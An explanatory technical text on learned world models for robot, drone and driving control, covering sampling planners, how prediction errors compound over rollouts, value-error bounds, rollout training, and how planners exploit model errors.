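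An agent that needs only rewards might not need to predict images. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains a latent model without an image decoder to predict the next latent state, the reward, and the value (the total reward expected from then on). Hansen, Su and Wang argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control. TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated tasks without retuning for each, and one version with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks. As of 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems.

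Training a model this way does little to make it represent anything that didn't affect the reward during training. Wang and colleagues warn that a latent state can be sufficient for the task and still omit information that matters for safety. If the car's training reward covered progress and contact with other vehicles, but no pedestrian stepped into the road during training, the model could fail to represent pedestrians and still predict every training reward correctly.

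V-JEPA 2-AC needs neither rewards nor generated images. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent representation of hidden parts of a clip. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a separate network to predict how each robot action changes the representation of the next frame. The encoder can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, which they see as an advantage. But because the encoder is frozen, training on robot data can't restore anything it discarded, even if the robot needs it.

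The quadrotor model of Rao and colleagues combines latent prediction with physics. It encodes the last half second of motion and commands, predicts the latent state forward, and converts the result into corrections to the drone's acceleration and rotation. Simple equations of motion then turn these into positions, speeds and angles. On simulated trajectories, a network that predicted the physical state directly had a mean position error of 8.80 m. The latent model had an error of 5.56 m with an ordinary output network and 1.43 m with the equations of motion. A latent model trained by reconstructing the recorded state had an error of 1.53 m with the same equations, so most of the improvement came from the physics.

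Many driving systems predict the movements of other road users separately from the car's own motion, which they calculate with equations. Some of these predictors output a path for each vehicle or person. Others, such as OccWorld, predict which parts of the three-dimensional space around the car will be occupied. Wang and colleagues note that models of this kind make geometry easier to check than a latent state does, but may miss rare or hidden objects and alternative futures. If a predictor doesn't take the car's planned action as an input, it predicts the same behaviour from a cyclist whether the car gives way or pulls out in front of her, so the planner can't compare how she would react to each action.

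### One control step of a sampling planner

The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost over a horizon of *H* steps:

J(a_0, …, a_{H−1}) = Σ_{k=1}^{H} c(ŝ_k, a_{k−1}),  where ŝ_k = f(ŝ_{k−1}, a_{k−1}).

Here ŝ_0 is the current state estimate and *c* is the cost of one step. With a neural network as *f*, no formula gives the best sequence, so many agents try a large number of random sequences and combine the best ones. The quadrotor uses a method of this type called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). One control step goes as follows:

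1. The planner makes 512 copies of its current plan and adds different random noise to the actions in each. It cuts off any command that exceeds the motors' limits.
2. The model rolls out all 512 sequences from the current state estimate, in steps of 0.05 s.
3. The planner scores each rollout. It penalises squared deviations from the desired path and from the desired commands, and averages the penalty over the horizon.
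4. It gives sequence *i* a weight proportional to exp(−(J_i − J_min)/λ), where J_min is the lowest cost found and λ is a setting called the temperature. The new plan is the weighted average of all the sequences.
5. The drone carries out the first action of the new plan. The planner then starts again from a new state estimate.

Suppose the car's planner had only three sequences, with costs of 10, 12 and 20, whose first actions are braking at 6 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² and holding speed. With λ = 2, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and the car brakes at 5.4 m/s². A higher λ would give more weight to the poor sequences. Rao and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, which is so low that a sequence whose cost is 0.001 above the best gets about 1/22,000 of its weight. For comparison, a constant position error of 10 cm adds 4 to the cost. In practice, the drone's new plan is close to the best of the 512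 samples.

Averaging can produce a plan that is worse than any of the good samples. If half of the best sequences pass a parked bus on the left and half on the right, their average steers the vehicle into the bus. Steps 1 to 5 don't roll out the averaged plan, so the planner wouldn't detect the collision. A low temperature makes a bad average less likely, but the plan then depends heavily on the model predicting one sample's outcome correctly.

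PETS, PlaNet and V-JEPA 2-AC use a related planner, the cross-entropy method. It draws action sequences using a bell curve for each action, keeps the best few, fits new bell curves to them and draws again. After several rounds, it takes the mean of the final curves. PlaNet starts from the same broad bell curves at every control step to avoid getting stuck near an old plan. TD-MPC2, which uses MPPI, instead starts from its previous plan, shifted forward by one step, and adds some sequences generated by a trained policy so the search needs fewer rounds.

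The planner can only avoid what happens within its horizon. If the car plans one second ahead and the bus starts to brake at full force, the car predicts no collision from holding its speed. At the end of that second, the gap is 9 m and the car is closing at 6 m/s. Replanning doesn't help, because the collision is 2 s away and enters the horizon only after 1 s, when the 0.8 s deadline has passed. TD-MPC2 deals with this by adding the learned value of the last predicted state to the rewards within the horizon. The value network would have to give that state a very low score, which it can do only if its training included enough similar situations.

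### Thousands of predictions per action

The number of model calls per action is the number of sequences times the number of steps in the horizon times the number of rounds. PETS makes 20 times as many calls because it rolls out each sequence 20 times, with random variations, to cover the range of possible outcomes.

The table compares three planners on real machines. Cosmos is a video-generation model from Nvidia. Assran and colleagues trained it further on the robot-arm data and tested it against their own model. Rao and colleagues list a horizon of 15 steps among their controller settings but use 20 in their analysis of computing time.

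| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC | SkyJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the predictive model | 7 billion | 300 million | about 9,000 |
| Sequences per round | 80 | 800 | 512 |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Steps in the horizon | 1 | 1 | 15 or 20 |
| Model calls per action | 800 | 8,000 | 7,680 or 10,240 |
| Time per action | 4 minutes | 16 s | about 10 ms |

V-JEPA 2-AC and the quadrotor model make roughly the same number of predictions per action, but the quadrotor chooses each action about 1,600 times faster, even though it runs on a small onboard computer and the robot arm's planner runs on a desktop graphics card. The quadrotor's model is tiny, and its input is a short list of physical quantities from GPS and other onboard sensors. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 s to choose one action. The arm can wait that long because the objects on the table stay where they are, but a car at 15 m/s would travel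 240 m in that time.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

Dreamer avoids the search at run time by using its model during training. It starts rollouts from latent states the encoder computed from recorded images. At each step, a policy network chooses an action, the transition network predicts the next latent state, and other networks predict the reward and the value. Training then changes the policy to increase the total predicted reward. On the machine, the agent still needs the encoder and the recurrent memory to estimate its current latent state, but it makes no rollouts.

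PILCO also used its model to train a controller in advance, but this approach works better with some models than with others. Chua and colleagues tried to train a policy through the PETS networks, but the method wasn't effective. They suspected that small changes in the policy had chaotic effects over a long rollout.

The drawback of training a policy in imagined rollouts is that it keeps the model's biases, such as predicting that buses only brake gently. If the buses in the rollouts never brake harder than 2 m/s², a car 12 m behind can wait 2.8 s after the bus starts to brake, then brake fully and still avoid contact. Training doesn't penalise a policy for waiting that long, but on the road the car has only 0.8 s when the bus brakes at full force. The policy may register the hard braking at once from its current sensor readings, but it has never been trained to respond quickly enough.

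Correcting the error is also harder with a policy, because engineers have to retrain the policy to apply a change and then test the result. If they improve a planning agent's model, the new predictions affect its next action. They can also add a new penalty or limit without retraining, as long as the model predicts the quantities involved. TD-MPC2 lies between the two approaches, because it plans at run time but relies on a trained value function for everything beyond the planning horizon.

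### Results on real machines

PlaNet, PETS and TD-MPC2 are best known for their results on simulated tasks, where a fall does no damage and the state of the system is easy to measure. PILCO controlled a real cart and pole, and Wang and colleagues credit DayDreamer with bringing Dreamer-style world-model learning to physical robots. The more recent hardware tests, on the quadrotor and the robot arm, both used learned models in places where the researchers had collected no training data.

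The quadrotor weighed 1.3 kg and flew in an outdoor area of 60 by 70 m. Its planner had a target rate of 100 updates a second and sent thrust and rotation commands to a conventional flight controller, which controlled the motors. Rao and colleagues flew each of five paths five times without further training on real flights. On a circle flown at up to 2.45 m/s, the drone's average (root-mean-square) distance from the desired position was 0.24 m. On the fastest path, a looping curve flown at up to 7.2 m/s, it was 0.45 m. When the same planner used a network that predicted the physical state directly, the errors were 0.39 m and 0.61 m.

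These figures show that a model trained only in simulation can fly a real drone. The flight tests compared only learned models, so they don't show whether such a model flies better than a well-tuned controller based on physical equations. The drone also followed paths the researchers had given it, and they left obstacle avoidance to future work. An average error of 0.45 m would rule out flying that fast through a gap half a metre wider than the drone, because such a gap leaves only 25 cm on each side.

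Rao and colleagues also changed the drone without retraining the model. The error on the circle rose to 0.33 m with different propellers and to 0.46 m with a 300 g payload, nearly double the original figure. The models that predicted the physical state directly did worse in both tests. The payload added only 23% to the drone's mass, and the simulator had varied the mass by up to 50% in either direction, although the researchers say that their data collection didn't cover these changes. The payload test therefore provides little evidence about changes well outside the training range.

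V-JEPA 2-AC controlled two robot arms in laboratories that don't appear in its training data. It received an image of the goal and searched for the action whose predicted latent state was closest to that of the image. Assran and colleagues ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arms reached the target position in every trial. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions without predicting their results, succeeded in 15% of the cup trials and 10% of the box trials after training on the same robot data. Cosmos, which the researchers tested in one laboratory, failed every pick-and-place trial.

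The percentages are rough because there were few trials. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place trials with the box in one laboratory and 50% in the other. Yet its success rate was only 25% on the separate task of just grasping the box.

The set-up affects both how well the model predicts and how much harm its errors do. When the camera can't see the robot's base, the images don't fully determine which direction an action will move the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked well. In another test, a 10 cm movement led to the goal, but the model's predictions favoured one of about 5 cm. This error does little harm on an arm that replans after every movement, because the arm can cover the remaining distance in further steps, but it could be serious in an emergency stop, where the first action has to be strong enough.

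The planner also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because large actions were rare in the training data, and looked only one action ahead. For the arm to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the researchers had to supply two extra images, one showing the object in the gripper and one showing it near its destination. Assran and colleagues say that planning the whole task at once is difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and because predictions become less accurate the longer the model runs on its own output.

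## How do small prediction errors grow?

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so it carries forward that prediction's error, which may shrink or grow, and adds a new error.

Let *s_k* be the true state after *k* steps and *ŝ_k* the predicted state, when the machine and the model receive the same actions. The real machine moves from one state to the next according to a function *F*, and the model approximates it with *f*. After the next step, the difference between prediction and truth is

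ŝ_{k+1} − s_{k+1} = f(ŝ_k) − F(s_k) = [f(ŝ_k) − f(s_k)] + [f(s_k) − F(s_k)].

The first bracket is the effect of starting from the wrong state. Let *a* be the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states (its Lipschitz constant). This bracket is then at most *a* times the present error *e_k*. The second bracket is the one-step error, which the model would make even from the correct state. If it never exceeds *ε*, then

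e_{k+1} ≤ a·e_k + ε.

Applying this rule *H* times gives

e_H ≤ a^H·e_0 + ε(1 + a + a² + … + a^{H−1}).

The first term is what remains of the error in the initial state estimate. The second is the sum of the one-step errors, each carried through the steps that follow it, from *H* − 1 steps for the oldest error to none for the latest. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) gives the same bound for latent states, assuming the initial state is correct.

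The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 0.1, in the state's units. The last column shows how much an initial error of 0.1 would add.

| *a* | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 40 steps | Added after 20 steps by an initial error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.74 | 18.7 | 734 | 3.8 |

After five steps, the three cases are still close together. A test that stops there would reveal little about the error at 20 steps.

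### Stable, neutral and unstable systems

When *a* is below 1, the system is stable and old errors fade. If a furnace is 5 °C hotter than the model predicted, it loses heat faster than predicted, so the difference shrinks. With *a* at 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, however long the rollout.

When *a* is 1, the system is neutral, and errors add up but don't grow by themselves. A trolley coasting on a level floor 10 cm from its predicted position will stay 10 cm off if its predicted speed is right, but if the speed is wrong too, the position error keeps growing. This happens in the bus example, where a model that predicts braking at 2 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² gets the gap wrong by only 2 cm after 0.1 s, but by 2 m after 1 s and 8 m after 2 s.

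In an unstable system, *a* is above 1, so a small deviation grows with each time step. For example, a pole 1 m long with its weight at the top falls faster the further it leans. Its deviation soon grows by about 17% every 0.05 s, or 23-fold in a second. Shorter time steps bring *a* closer to 1 but don't slow this growth, because each second then contains more steps.

These figures are upper bounds, and the actual error is often much smaller. It reaches the bound only if every one-step error is as large as possible and pushes in the worst direction. With *a* at 1, twenty errors of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 2.0, while twenty independent random errors of that typical size partly cancel and add up to about 0.45. A small persistent bias can therefore do more harm than larger random errors. Physical limits also eventually stop the growth, as when a falling pole reaches the floor.

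The bound also depends on accurate values of *a* and *ε*, and engineers rarely know either for a neural network. They can't use the average error on test data as *ε*, because *ε* has to cover the worst case. If engineers have a trustworthy bound, a planner can use it to keep a safety margin that widens the further ahead it predicts.

### The model's own output as input

Rollouts also go wrong for a reason that a one-step test doesn't measure. The same difference can be split in another way:

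ŝ_{k+1} − s_{k+1} = [F(ŝ_k) − F(s_k)] + [f(ŝ_k) − F(ŝ_k)].

The first bracketed term now depends on the real machine's stability. The second is the model's one-step error at the predicted state, which may be unlike anything in the training data. One-step training, also called teacher forcing, always gives the model a recorded state as input. Rao and colleagues point out that in a rollout, the model instead receives a state that its accumulated error has shifted away from the true trajectory.

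In recordings of a walking robot, for example, the joint angles, joint speeds and foot contacts are always physically consistent. After a few steps, the model may predict a physically impossible combination, and the training data has no examples of what follows one. Its next error may therefore be larger than any in the one-step tests, which moves the following input even further from the training data. Some latent rollouts instead drift back towards states like those in the training data, so they look plausible even though they are wrong.

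### From wrong states to wrong values

A planner compares actions by their predicted rewards, so what matters is how far an error in the dynamics changes the total. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, bounds this change. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Here *π* is a policy, *V^π(s)* is the expected sum of discounted future rewards from state *s* on the real machine, and *V̂^π(s)* is the same quantity in the model. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps in the future is weighted by *γ^t*, where the discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1. The largest error in the expected reward at any state is *ε_R*. The largest error in the transition probabilities is *ε_T*, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted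 probabilities of every possible next state. If the model shifts 0.01 of the probability from one next state to another, *ε_T* is 0.02, because both probabilities are off by 0.01.

The fraction 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Suppose the model predicts rewards exactly but misplaces 1% of the probability at every step. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, the value can be at most 10 and the bound on its error is 0.9. With 100 steps, the value can be at most 100 and the bound is 99, so it rules out almost nothing. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods keep their rollouts below about ten steps because the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

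Part of the growth comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr show that the usual argument lets the model misplace a new share of the probability at each step, until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, and get the bound

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

In the 100-step example, this bound is 49.7 instead of 99. No smaller bound holds in general, because some cases reach it. For instance, a robot might earn a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright and have a 1% chance per step of falling and never getting up. If the model predicts no falls, its one-step predictions are 99% right, but it gives the policy a value of 100 when the true value is about 50.

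On the real machine, a policy that is optimal in the model can do worse than the best policy by twice the bound. This is because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one, and an optimiser tends to pick overvalued policies.

The lemma has a serious limitation for physical machines, because its error measure, *ε_T*, doesn't reflect how far a prediction is from the truth. If the model and the machine are both deterministic and the model puts the bus 1 cm from its true position, the two distributions don't overlap, so *ε_T* has its maximum value, 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the misplaced probability would have to move. Its bound on multi-step error depends on a Lipschitz constant, as the recursion does.

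### What drives the growth in practice

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained one-step neural networks on several systems and measured how the error changed along a rollout. The simplest system was linear, with three state variables, and they could set the factor by which its deviations grow or shrink (the eigenvalue, *ρ*). They also simulated a pole on a cart, a robot arm and a quadrotor, and used recordings from a real 27 g quadrotor and a four-legged robot. In the simulations, they trained on 100 trajectories and tested on 100 others.

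The system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on error growth. When *ρ* was well below 1, the error soon settled at a steady level. The error became much larger as *ρ* approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. More random noise in the system raised the error without making it grow faster. Going from 3 state variables to 81 had little effect on the growth when the strength of the dynamics stayed the same. No type of model was the most accurate on every system.

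These results fit the recursion, but the linear experiment was harder than learning the dynamics of a single machine. Each trajectory had its own randomly drawn dynamics, so the network couldn't learn exactly what an action would do. Removing the effect of the actions cut the error about a hundredfold. In most cases, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

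Most of the tests fed the model recorded actions. In another, a controller chose each action from the predicted state, so errors in the state also changed the action. The error rose about tenfold on all three simulated robots. Policies trained in imagined rollouts also choose actions from predicted states, so a model's accuracy on recorded actions can overstate how reliable those rollouts are.

On the real quadrotor, a lower sampling rate improved the predictions, even though the same number of steps then covered more time. The state changes more between readings that are further apart, so sensor noise makes up a smaller part of each recorded change.

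### Training on rollouts

If rollouts give a model inputs that were absent from its training data, engineers can train it on those inputs. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) does this with a recurrent network for legged robots and robot arms. The model receives 32 recorded steps (0.64 s at 50 steps a second), then predicts the next eight, each time using its earlier predictions as input. The loss averages the error over all eight, so training also adjusts the network's response to its own mistakes. With a single predicted step, the method reduces to teacher forcing.

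Li and colleagues reported that training on rollouts gave lower rollout errors than teacher forcing in every environment they tested. Their model also had lower errors than three other network designs, but they had trained those with teacher forcing. One of the three, a recurrent state-space model like PlaNet's, did about as well as theirs once it was trained on rollouts, so the training method seems to account for much of the improvement. Training on rollouts is slower than teacher forcing because the model has to compute the predictions one after another.

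The researchers then trained policies on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or 2 s. The policies controlled two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1, without further training. The policy scored 0.90 on a measure of how well the robot followed speed commands, the same as one trained in a conventional physics simulator. The model had learned from 6 million simulated transitions, while the conventional method used 250 million. When the researchers let the policy and model keep learning from new experience, still in simulation, the policy exploited small model errors and failed more than 20 times on average. They judged this too risky for a real robot.

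An independent reproduction supports the main claim about training. Singh (*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, 2026) rebuilt the model and trained it on ten 20-second recordings of ANYmal D, holding out each recording once for testing. After 368 predicted steps, or about 7 s, the one-step model had 5.9 times the error of the rollout-trained one, and it did worse on all ten recordings. In a more detailed test on two of them, the normalised error was 3.8 for the one-step model and 0.54 for the rollout-trained one. The one-step model's long rollouts were less accurate than always predicting the average state, which gave an error of 0.94.

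For the first predicted step, the models' ranking reversed by a small margin on short test windows, though in only six of the ten recordings. A model with a better one-step score can therefore be far worse over a long horizon. Singh used data from one robot with one gait on flat ground, 0.13% of the amount the original used. He also trained no policy, so the result doesn't show how much control improves.

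The benefit of rollout training depends on the system. *Learning Aerosol Coagulation Dynamics in Latent Space with a Scale-Covariant Neural ODE* (2026) compared the two kinds of training for predicting how airborne particles stick together over 48 hours. Rollout training made the predicted latent state more accurate at long lead times, but the mean error in the total number of particles was nearly the same, at 0.84% against 0.90%. Neither model's rollouts diverged.

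*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows when each type of model is better for linear systems. If the model receives the full state and has the right form, one-step training gives the lowest prediction error once there is plenty of data. If the sensors measure only part of the state, a model with a separate predictor for each future step can be much less biased than a one-step model.

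A model that predicts one step well can still be wrong over several steps if its sensor readings are noisy. Suppose deviations in a furnace's temperature shrink by 10% per step, and half of the variance in the thermometer's readings is noise. The best one-step prediction from a single reading is then 45% of the measured deviation, because on average half of that deviation is noise and 90% of the rest remains. A rollout treats each prediction as a new reading and multiplies by 45% again, so it predicts that less than 2% of the measured deviation will remain after five steps. The correct figure is about 30%, because the noise should be discounted only once. A predictor trained directly on readings five steps apart would learn the correct figure, but it needs its own parameters and may need more data.

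*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed a network that directly predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions. Song and colleagues' recent version outputs every state along the way in one pass, and the agent carries out only the first action before predicting again. These models never take their own predictions as input, so an error in one predicted state isn't fed into the next prediction. Their predictions for distant steps can still be wrong if the model has learned the dynamics badly or lacks information about the present state.

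### What replanning repairs

Model predictive control limits drift by starting each new rollout from a fresh state estimate. If *a* is 1.2 and the one-step error is 0.1, a prediction that restarts from the correct state every five steps stays within 0.74 of the truth, while an uncorrected one is off by 18.7 after 20 steps. Lambert and colleagues found that one-step errors measured from true states didn't grow later in a trajectory. These errors even shrank in their simulated robots, as the controllers brought the machines to rest. Drift in an old rollout therefore needn't make the next one worse.

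But replanning corrects only the start of the rollout. If the planner looks 20 steps ahead, the last step of every new plan is still 20 steps from a measured state, so its error can reach 18.7. The planner may choose its first action based on that unreliable prediction.

Replanning also can't help when an error is detected too late to correct. Suppose a drone is descending at 6 m/s and its model predicts that full thrust will slow it at 6 m/s², which would stop it in 3 m. It applies full thrust at a height of 3.5 m. Because of a heavy payload, it slows at only 4 m/s² and needs 4.5 m. After a tenth of a second, the sensors show a speed of 5.6 m/s instead of the predicted 5.4 m/s. The controller can detect the error, but it is already using full thrust, so the drone hits the ground at 2.8 m/s.

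A persistent bias affects every new plan. Suppose the car behind the bus measures the gap and both speeds perfectly and replans continuously, but its model always predicts that the bus will brake at 2 m/s² when it actually brakes at 6 m/s². Replanning shortens the wait before full braking from 2.8 s to about 1.3 s, because each new plan starts from a smaller gap and a slower bus. This is still later than the 0.8 s deadline, so a car that brakes only when its predictions require it hits the bus at a closing speed of 7.6 m/s.

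Such biases can come from simple mistakes. In the evaluation code released with *Robotic World Model*, Singh found that each state was paired with the action from one step too early, a shift of 20 ms. The shift raised the one-step error by 55%. A controller with the same misalignment would make that error each time it replanned. Rao and colleagues' drone also replanned frequently, but the payload still made it less accurate.

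Some hazards appear too late for any new plan to prevent a collision. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 18.75 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked bus 12 m ahead, the car will hit her at 9 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. At 12 m/s it could have stopped in 12 m, but the planner would have had to slow the car before she came into view.

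## Why do planners choose actions the model gets wrong?

Compounding error affects any long rollout, however the actions were chosen. A planner adds another problem because it compares many rollouts and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. A plan can look good because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the prediction alone doesn't show which. Model exploitation is a planner's or policy's preference for actions that look good only because of the model's errors.

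Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each of which would really cost 10. The predictions carry independent errors that follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The average predicted cost is about 10, so the model looks unbiased. But the planner picks the lowest of the 100 predictions, which on average lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen plan has an expected predicted cost of about 7.5, and it still costs 10. Comparing more plans widens the difference:

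| Plans compared | Expected predicted cost of the chosen plan | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 10 |

This effect is known as the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) takes from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, distinguishes a wrong estimate of the chosen option's value from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. Choosing among the 100 plans causes no regret because they are all equally good, but the wrong estimate can still be dangerous. If the car is supposed to stop whenever its best plan costs more than 8, the planner will usually drive on because it underestimates that cost.

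### More search, worse plans

Regret appears when the model predicts some plans less reliably than others. Suppose half of the candidates are familiar manoeuvres that cost 10, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other half are unlike anything in the training data and cost 15, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. With 20 candidates, the planner picks an unfamiliar plan about 5% of the time. With 2,000 candidates in the same proportions, this rises to about 98%, because the model almost always underestimates the cost of at least one of the thousand unfamiliar plans by enough for the planner to choose it. The expected true cost of the chosen plan rises from about 10.2 to 14.9.

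Similar plans have similar errors, so 2,000 candidate plans offer fewer chances of a large error than 2,000 independent draws would. But the cross-entropy method draws each round of candidates near the best ones from the previous round. If those looked good because of a model error, the method searches the same region more thoroughly.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how further search affects a plan's real results by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round. Their clearest case is Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner used DINO-WM, a published latent world model, and sampled 300 action sequences per round. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In round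 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two sequences carried over to their true costs. By round 20, the share was 44%, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units per unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model learned both rates and had a normal validation loss, yet it predicted only half the change in position that an action causes. The planner's final plans used actions that were much too large. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%.

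Restricting every action to the range found in the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%. It didn't help on Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube to a target, because only 3% of the planned actions were outside that range. Most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Longer search doesn't always do this much harm. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and counted how often the final plan failed on a problem that a plan from an earlier round had solved. The share was 14% to 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six, two of which had no such failures. Replanning also reversed much of the harm. On Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds, success reached 88% once the agent could make a second plan from where the first had left it.

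A better optimiser can make a controller perform worse by exploiting the model's errors. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, compared two optimisers on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the same PETS models. The cross-entropy method achieved an average return of about 11,000. Adam, which follows the model's gradients and is efficient at training networks, failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, neither optimiser exploited the model, because it was accurate after a few episodes and the plans stayed among familiar states.

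Boney and colleagues add that replanning can make the exploitation of model errors worse when each search continues from the previous plan, because the optimiser then spends more rounds on each action. PlaNet avoids this by starting each search from scratch.

### How much can the planner lose?

A short proof limits the damage. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan *u* and D̂(u) its predicted cost. The planner chooses û, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while u* is the plan with the lowest true cost. Let *g* be the largest gap between predicted and true cost, in either direction, over all the candidates. Then

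D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g.

The outer steps hold because no prediction is off by more than *g*. The middle step holds because û has the lowest predicted cost, so D̂(û) can't exceed D̂(u*). The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 2*g* above that of the best plan. This is the central theorem of a preprint by You et al. No smaller multiple of *g* is enough to guarantee the bound. If the best plan has a true cost of 10 and another has a true cost of 12, errors of 1 in opposite directions give both a predicted cost of 11, and the planner may pick either.

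The proof applies to any kind of model or machine, assuming the search finds the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If the chosen plan's predicted cost is higher than that minimum, the bound rises by the difference.

Since *g* is the largest gap over all the candidates, one badly mispredicted plan makes the bound useless. Whether that plan does any harm depends on the direction of the error. Suppose three plans have true costs of 10, 11 and 1,000, and the last ends in a crash. If the model predicts 2,000 for the crash, the choice doesn't change. If it predicts 50 for the best plan, the planner takes the next best and loses 1. But if it predicts 9 for the crash, the planner chooses the crash and loses 990. Only an underestimated cost can attract the planner to a bad plan. You et al. call such a plan a hole.

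They also claim that only underestimates affect the loss, which is slightly stronger than their formula supports. The formula limits the loss to the overestimate of the best plan's cost plus the largest underestimate among the candidates. An overestimate matters when there is only one safe plan. If the car's model wrongly predicts that full braking will end in a skid worse than hitting the bus, the planner will reject the one action that prevents a collision. Overestimates add little to the loss when several plans are nearly as good as the best, as they usually are in ordinary driving.

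### Accurate on the data, wrong elsewhere

Engineers can't measure *g* directly, because that would mean carrying out every candidate plan. They usually measure the average error on held-out data instead, which limits the planning error in one case. You et al. prove that if no kind of situation appears in the planner's rollouts more than *w* times as often as in the data, the mean squared one-step error over those rollouts is at most *w* times the mean squared error on the data. With *w* = 4 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the data, the root-mean-square error in planning is at most 0.2. This is a good reason to keep plans within situations that the data covers well.

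The result still applies to the average error. Among 100 transitions, one could have ten times the typical error if the other 99 had none, and the planner may well choose the plan that contains it. But the error has a limit, and better training lowers that limit.

The guarantee no longer holds once a candidate leads to a situation that isn't in the data. A model can have no error on the data and an arbitrarily large error in the new situation, because nothing in training or testing constrained its prediction there. The planner can reach such situations through the actions it considers. For example, recordings of a driver won't include swerves at full lock in traffic, but a planner that samples steering commands will include some and need a prediction for each. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), gradient-based planners often propose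 action sequences that lead to such situations, since nothing in the optimisation keeps the actions close to those seen in training.

Boney and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They ran the reactor under conventional PI controllers with randomly chosen targets and trained a recurrent network on the recordings. A gradient-based planner then used the network to raise the production rate from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The planner changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor departed from the predicted trajectory, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kPa. The PI controllers made the same change without trouble. The planner carried out its whole plan without replanning, so the test shows what a single search can propose but doesn't show how a complete MPC system would have performed.

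You et al. tested how well validation loss, the prediction error on held-out data, predicts success at control. They trained latent world models on two simulated tasks, TwoRoom (moving through a door to a goal) and PushT (pushing an object into place). For each task, they used one-step and rollout training, with three random seeds per method. They then used each model with a cross-entropy planner to perform the task. On PushT, the three one-step models had validation losses within about 8% of each other, but their success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

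Another measure did track success, with a rank correlation of 0.62. It compares predicted rollouts with real outcomes, as held-out tests do, but on states that the planner's own candidate actions can reach. Computing it requires carrying out those actions, either in a simulator or on a machine that can withstand some failures. In this study, choosing between models by this score worked no better than choosing by their measured success rates.

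Success rates also differed between saved versions of a single model. The version from the tenth pass through the data had the lowest validation loss and succeeded in 90% of trials, while the version from the ninth pass had a higher loss but succeeded in 98%.

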